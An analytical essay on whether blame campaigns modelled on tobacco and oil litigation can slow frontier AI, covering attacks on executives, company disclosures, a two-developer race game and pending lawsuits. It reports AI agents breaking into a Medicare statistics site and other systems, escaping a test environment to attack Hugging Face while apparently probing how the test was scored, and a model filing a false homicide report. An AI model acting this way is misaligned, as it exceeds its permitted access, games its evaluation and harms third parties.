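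People do get angry when a specific harm has a name attached. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* quotes a woman who said "they should all be in jail" in response to a report of 23,000 images of children linked to one of Elon Musk's companies. She might have said the same about a company she had never heard of. None of these researchers appear to have tested this by naming an unfamiliar company, although the test would be cheap.

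### Threats and attacks

OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 because a senior member of the activist group Stop AI had allegedly made a threat. Stop AI said he had assaulted a colleague who would not give him access to the group's money, and had said things that made the colleague fear he might get a weapon and use it against AI company staff. The group said it had told the police and warned OpenAI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

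Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reported that he had a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction and had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within two days police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, over shots fired at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued.

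Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those in the industry who blamed inflammatory talk by "doomers" for the petrol bomb. He had an interest in saying so, since the doomers want to restrict his company. He was also using a villain framing himself, by blaming an identifiable group of critics for one man's crime.

Lehane could still be partly right. The suspect had apparently read the arguments, and they plausibly gave him a reason to act. But nobody can tell from the public record what he would have done without them. He may have been angry already and looking for a cause, in which case he might have found another one online. The list of executives suggests that he blamed particular people, but anyone planning to attack executives would need their addresses, whatever the motive.

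Even if the arguments did influence him, the villain framing may not have been responsible. Someone certain that AI will soon kill everyone has a motive to stop it by force even if he thinks Altman is a decent man making a terrible mistake. Campaigners could therefore drop every insult and still frighten somebody into violence. To avoid that risk completely, they would have to stop telling people about a danger that many campaigners sincerely believe in and that heads of AI companies have also described.

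Transformer argues that climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without causing the violence against oil executives one might expect, perhaps because organised protest gives angry people something else to do. The comparison is only partly reassuring about AI. Thousands of companies sell fossil fuels and the damage builds up slowly, so few people think killing an oil executive would save the climate. Someone who believes a handful of companies will end the world within a few years could more easily persuade himself that one attack would help.

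Public opinion research won't settle how large this risk is. A message that reached 10 million people and pushed one in 5 million to violence would produce two attackers, too few for any survey to detect. The same message might also steer a few people away from violence by giving them a march to attend, and surveys would miss that too.

Campaign groups can at least choose who speaks for them. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to explain AI risk to the public. Clips then emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the companies' labs and "burn them down". The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. Most listeners would probably have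 understood him that way, but he couldn't control whether others took him literally.

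## How far the earlier campaigns fit AI developers

Even if campaigners avoid hiring anyone who talks about burning down laboratories, what worked against cigarette companies may not work against AI developers. The earlier campaigns suggest six conditions that make it easier to blame a company and to achieve something useful by doing so.

| Condition | Tobacco | Oil | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
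| Few identifiable producers | Yes | Dozens, many of them state-owned | Yes | Yes, though some are in China |
| Hidden knowledge | Yes, for decades | Companies published the science but misled the public | Unpublished research of mixed quality | Not about the main danger, possibly about incidents |
| Visible victims | Yes | Yes, but hard to link to one company | Yes, many of them children | Hacked organisations, families of chatbot users |
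| A product people can do without | Yes, once they have quit | No | Mostly | Yes, for models that nobody has built yet |
| A ready substitute | Patches, gum, e-cigarettes | Few in 1990, many now | Other ways to reach friends | Existing models |
| Stopping one company reduces the harm | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly, and it may help a less careful rival |

None of the earlier campaigns met the last condition. If Philip Morris had closed in 1998, its customers would have switched to other companies' brands, such as Camel. The tobacco settlement reduced smoking because it raised the price of nearly every cigarette. So the tobacco precedent supports rules for the whole AI industry much better than it supports a campaign to close OpenAI.

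AI fits the earlier campaigns well in having few major producers. In November 2026 a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which together make most of the leading American models. By contrast, Richard Heede had to add up 90 producers to account for 63 per cent of industrial emissions. But an American court can't give orders to a Chinese developer, and once a company has let people download a model, no court can recall every copy.

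Stanton Glantz contrasts tobacco, which nobody needs, with energy, which everybody needs. AI falls somewhere in between, since many people and businesses already rely on AI models. But most campaigners want to stop companies from building more powerful models, which would leave today's available, so a freeze on AI would be much easier to live with than a freeze on oil. People would still lose out if the next models would have helped to cure diseases, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects. Campaigners also have a reason to hurry, because each new model becomes harder to withdraw once people depend on it.

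### What the developers have hidden

"Exxon knew" was news because the company had spent years telling the public something else. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have acknowledged the risk of extinction from AI publicly. In May 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Campaigners therefore can't present the companies' knowledge of this risk as a revelation.

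The nonprofits try to use this openness against the companies. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that their complaint quotes Amodei and Elon Musk on AI's potential to destroy civilisation. In Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, says that companies may not lawfully develop and release products they know to be unsafe. Like David Kessler's case for regulating nicotine, this argument depends on what the companies knew and does not require proof that they deceived anyone.

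A public warning is not quite an admission of wrongdoing, however. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and that good choices can make it very small. An airline could say much the same about crashes. The nonprofits have to show that the companies are taking an unreasonable risk, and quotations about how bad a disaster would be don't show how likely one is.

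A charge of deception needs a narrower subject, such as a particular accident or promise. The best-documented example comes from Australia. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending when it broke into a government statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved some unpublished data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and texts tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs. The company told the government on 10 September, through an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

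OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach. It can say it hadn't noticed the breach for up to 54 of those days, but it knew for at least 29. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He apologised and said OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information.

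His explanation is believable for part of the delay. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and checking that takes time. But the website remained vulnerable while OpenAI checked, and the company could have reported the weakness immediately and sent the rest later. The government was slow too. Nobody there dealt with the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

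Campaigners can fairly accuse OpenAI of telling Australia about the breach late. A cover-up is harder to allege, because OpenAI reported the breach itself and Kwon agreed that Australia might not have discovered it otherwise. Google may have more to explain. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Google said the break-ins happened during a test of the model's cybersecurity skills, but that does not explain why it took four months to disclose them publicly.

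Anthropic has also disclosed an incident late, revealing only in the autumn that in July one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

The more serious charge against Anthropic concerns its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It made that commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

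Anthropic published its decision to drop the pledge, so it concealed nothing. But it had benefited from the pledge while it was in place. Amodei says that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Somebody who turned down a better-paid job because of the pledge has a fair complaint, even if Anthropic was right to drop it.

What companies ask for in public can also be compared with their leaders' political spending. Leading the Future, a network of political groups launched in August 2025, supports candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and opposes those who don't. Transformer lists Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, among the backers who gave it more than $100 million. On 30 November 2026 Brockman and Sam Altman published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI should become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause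 and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Voters could reasonably ask Brockman how the donation and the statement fit together.

He can answer that a donation from Brockman isn't a donation from OpenAI, and that Leading the Future says it wants one national law instead of fifty state ones. OpenAI gave a similar reason for opposing California's Senate Bill 1047. This position is consistent, but it has also been convenient while Congress hasn't passed a national law. It would be more convincing if the same donors funded candidates who promised to vote for a strict one.

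Anthropic's spending matches its statements more closely. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. Some critics object that it wants rules only rich companies can afford to follow, but they are questioning its motives, not accusing it of hypocrisy. Mark Zuckerberg never signed the 2023 statement, so he doesn't contradict it if Meta opposes regulation.

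### Incidents and victims

For years, people who feared losing control of AI could cite forecasts but few events. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Anthropic, Meta and Google then reported that their own models had broken into other organisations during tests. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

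People who have examined the incidents describe the cause differently. METR studied the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. OpenAI said that its agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety.

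These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A driver who speeds to meet a manager's noon delivery deadline is still doing the job, even though nobody ordered the speeding. Similarly, OpenAI's staff didn't ask any agent to attack Hugging Face, but they set the task, removed some of the usual safeguards and decided how closely to watch the agents.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the big developers had found. The company has a point about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's culture can't fully explain it if models from four companies with different managers all broke into other people's systems within a few months.

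The reply works less well for how OpenAI handled that behaviour. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that for weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, and that it discovered the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has tested these claims. Ignoring the signs and missing them are different accusations. OpenAI misled people if staff saw the signs and managers kept promising strict control, but if nobody saw them, the company may have believed its assurances even though they were wrong.

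The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. The higher count does not necessarily make OpenAI's record worse than that of Anthropic, which announced three break-ins in July. The companies may not be counting the same thing, and a company that searched less would have less to admit. Anthropic found its three in a review of 141,000 test runs, whereas OpenAI's review covers billions of runs and costs it more than $500,000 a day.

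The organisations that AI agents hacked are not very sympathetic victims, but the families of people harmed by chatbots are more like the parents who faced Zuckerberg in the Senate. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, some of them teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The nonprofits' lawsuit combines both kinds of harm. *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, the announcement as reproduced by Orlando Advocate, quotes Brooke Istook, who runs Heat Initiative, a children's safety group that joined the suit. She spoke first of chatbots that "push kids toward suicide" and then of systems that companies may be unable to control.

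A judge could believe everything the families say and still see no reason to stop companies from training new models. The obvious remedy for a chatbot that encourages suicide is to change the chatbot, as the states made Meta change Instagram. Grieving parents may draw more attention to a campaign against superintelligence, but their losses are weak evidence for its central claim.

### Two developers in a race

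A simple example shows why blame may fail to slow AI down. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause or keep building more powerful models. The numbers are invented and rate how good each company thinks an outcome is for itself, taking the danger into account. A's score comes first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| **A continues** | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

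If B pauses, A gets 9 by continuing and 6 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 3 by continuing and 1 by pausing. A is better off continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both paused.

Suppose campaigners shame any developer that continues, which lowers its payoff by 1 through lost customers and recruits. A then gets 8 from continuing if B pauses and 2 if B continues, still more than the 6 and 1 it would get from pausing. Both developers therefore continue, and the shaming only leaves them slightly worse off.

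Much stronger blame could change the result. If it lowered each developer's payoff from continuing by more than 3, both would pause. But campaigners tend to focus on one company. If they lower A's payoff from continuing by 4 and leave B's unchanged, A pauses and gets 1, while B continues and gets 9. The danger may be no smaller, and it may be greater if B is the less careful developer.

A rule can get both companies to pause when moderate blame doesn't. If a government imposes a fine of 5 on any developer that continues, A gets 4 by continuing when B pauses and minus 2 by continuing when B continues. Pausing is now better in both cases, so both companies pause and each gets 6, twice what it got without the rule. A selfish developer could therefore sincerely want the rule.

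The rule has to be enforceable. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the fine averages 2.5 per violation, and a company again does better by continuing whenever the other pauses. With these numbers, inspectors have to catch more than 60 per cent of violations to remove that incentive. This is a good argument for Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

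The table also explains why Anthropic dropped its pledge. A company that promises to pause even if its rivals continue commits to accepting the 1 in the table whenever they do. Critics can blame Anthropic for breaking that promise, but they might do better to blame it for making one it was unlikely to keep.

Real developers may not value the outcomes this way. If A fears a disaster enough, continuing alone might be worth 5 to it instead of 9. It would then pause if it was sure B would too, and the two could slow down without any fine if each could check on the other. The protesters who asked chief executives to promise to stop if everyone else did were in effect asking whether they would rather pause together than continue alone. In a partial answer, Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but he wants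 everyone to slow down.

There are also more than two players. After Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September, Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. An American law could solve the problem among American companies but would leave a similar one between the United States and China.

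Blame can still help indirectly if anger at companies persuades legislators to pass the rule. Because making A's managers miserable changes very little, campaigners who use blame this way would do well to judge their success by whether the rule passes.

### Choices that the race doesn't force

OpenAI can't use the race with Google as an excuse for waiting to tell Australia, because emailing on 12 August would not have given Google even a day's advantage. When a company can do the right thing without falling behind, it makes sense to blame it for not acting.

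Suppose the embarrassment of reporting an incident does a company 1 unit of harm, whatever its rivals do, and the blame for concealing one does 2 units. If people are certain to find out, the company will report. But they often won't find out. If an incident has only a 5 per cent chance of coming to light, the blame has to do more than 20 units of harm before reporting becomes the better choice.

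Campaigners need to be careful about which companies they punish most. OpenAI faced weeks of criticism in Australia because it had admitted an incident. If people treat a late admission as harshly as a cover-up, companies may decide to keep quiet about incidents or not look for them.

Criticism seems to have improved disclosure. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework that puts transparency first even when the importance of an incident is uncertain, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*. By then OpenAI had faced two months of questions about Hugging Face. Anger in Australia can't have prompted the framework, because the prime minister had not yet made the Medicare breach public. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now notifies those affected immediately.

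A legal duty would be more reliable. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome the mandatory reporting Australia is considering, and a US government task force has ordered AI companies to report incidents at once. California already gives developers 15 days to report the most serious incidents to the state, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Neither state law requires a company whose agent breaks into an organisation's systems to tell that organisation.

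Other choices demand more of a company than sending an email but less than a pause. Monitoring agents properly takes computing power that a company could use for its next model, so the race gives it some reason to monitor less. Kwon said that OpenAI now devotes a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to improving alignment, meaning how reliably its models do what people intend. OpenAI evidently could have devoted more before July. Blame fits best when a company gives up little by acting well, and it becomes less useful the more a company would have to give up by acting alone.

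### When the accused ask for limits

Staff at AI companies asked for a slower pace in July 2026, and some chief executives followed in September, whereas cigarette manufacturers in the 1960s were not asking the government to slow them down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's head wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and named commercial incentives as one cause of a race to the bottom. Altman publicly agreed that the pace needed to be controlled.

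The nonprofits' complaint mentions employees who resigned in protest, among them David Robinson, a former safety official at OpenAI, who said in October that the risks were much larger than a nuclear power station melting down. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone believes what they say about AI, though it doesn't make them right.

Chief executives' motives are harder to judge, because they can ask for a law without giving up much. Amodei has done more than ask, announcing on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is half its lead. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving models to safety and security work, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 other employees.

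However, Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), and its smaller research projects continued during the delay. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help with research on future ones, while Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year with a six-week stoppage would still bring as much progress as about 21 months at the old rate.

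Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't think caution would ruin the company. One day's trading isn't evidence of Amodei's motives, though, and the price may have risen for other reasons.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that leading developers would end up writing the rules aimed at them and keeping newcomers out. Philip Morris's competitors made a similar objection to the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris supported the law, and competitors nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act because limits on advertising tend to protect the leading brand. The law was still worth having. Voters should read a rule more closely when the biggest company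 in the market supports it, but they don't have to reject it.

thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, makes a better criticism. Anthropic hopes to lead rivals into a "race to the top" on safety by staying at the front of the field, but staying at the front also makes them build faster. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes doesn't.

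Amodei is probably both sincere and self-interested. In the payoff table, a rule that binds everyone raises each company's score from 3 to 6, so a chief executive would ask for one whether he was frightened or greedy, and the request alone can't show his motive. The six-week delay is better evidence, because Anthropic accepted it without knowing whether anyone else would slow down, even though the policy it had adopted in February gave it an excuse not to delay. If its safeguards aren't ready in January, its decision on whether to extend the delay will be even better evidence.

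These calls make it harder for campaigners to portray developers as denying the danger, as tobacco executives did. They also help campaigners ask for a law, since a company that has said it wants one will find it awkward to oppose a reasonable bill.

### Courts and Congress by December 2026

American officials and campaigners had opened at least six sets of cases or investigations by early December.

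| Who acted | When in 2026 | Against | Main charge | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | OpenAI | It misrepresented how safe ChatGPT is | A request to bar new models without outside oversight is pending |
| Federal Trade Commission | Confirmed in September | AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic | None yet | Demands for documents and testimony |
| Eight states | October | OpenAI | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | Pending |
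| Four nonprofits | 12 November | Five developers | Building dangerous AI is a public nuisance and an unfair business practice | Pending |
| California | 16 November | OpenAI | It misled and endangered the public | Pending |
| Arizona | Announced about 18 November | OpenAI and other companies | Possible crimes, after AI agents apparently got into banks | Criminal investigation |

These cases could produce the internal documents that campaigners lack. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering incidents, safeguards and marketing. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general. If the case goes ahead, a judge can decide what OpenAI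 has to hand over.

OpenAI gave Florida much the same answer as it gave California, that policy should apply to the entire industry and "not just one company". The strength of that answer depends on what the state wants. An order that stopped only OpenAI from building new models would produce the outcome in the payoff table where one developer pauses and the others continue. But if California only requires OpenAI to monitor its tests properly, the company can comply whatever Google does.

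The nonprofits avoid that difficulty by suing five developers at once, but they face others. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to show that they lost money or property. An organisation can sometimes meet that test with money it spent dealing with the problem. The first judge in Kivalina's suit against the oil companies ruled that the dispute was a matter for politicians, and a judge may decide the same about a freeze on a whole industry.

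Congress has passed no such law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled and that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. With this in mind, Amodei published five principles that would require companies to assess risks before training a model as well as before releasing it, and would let a regulator block models that failed its tests.

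Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and if he vetoed either kind of bill, its supporters would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.
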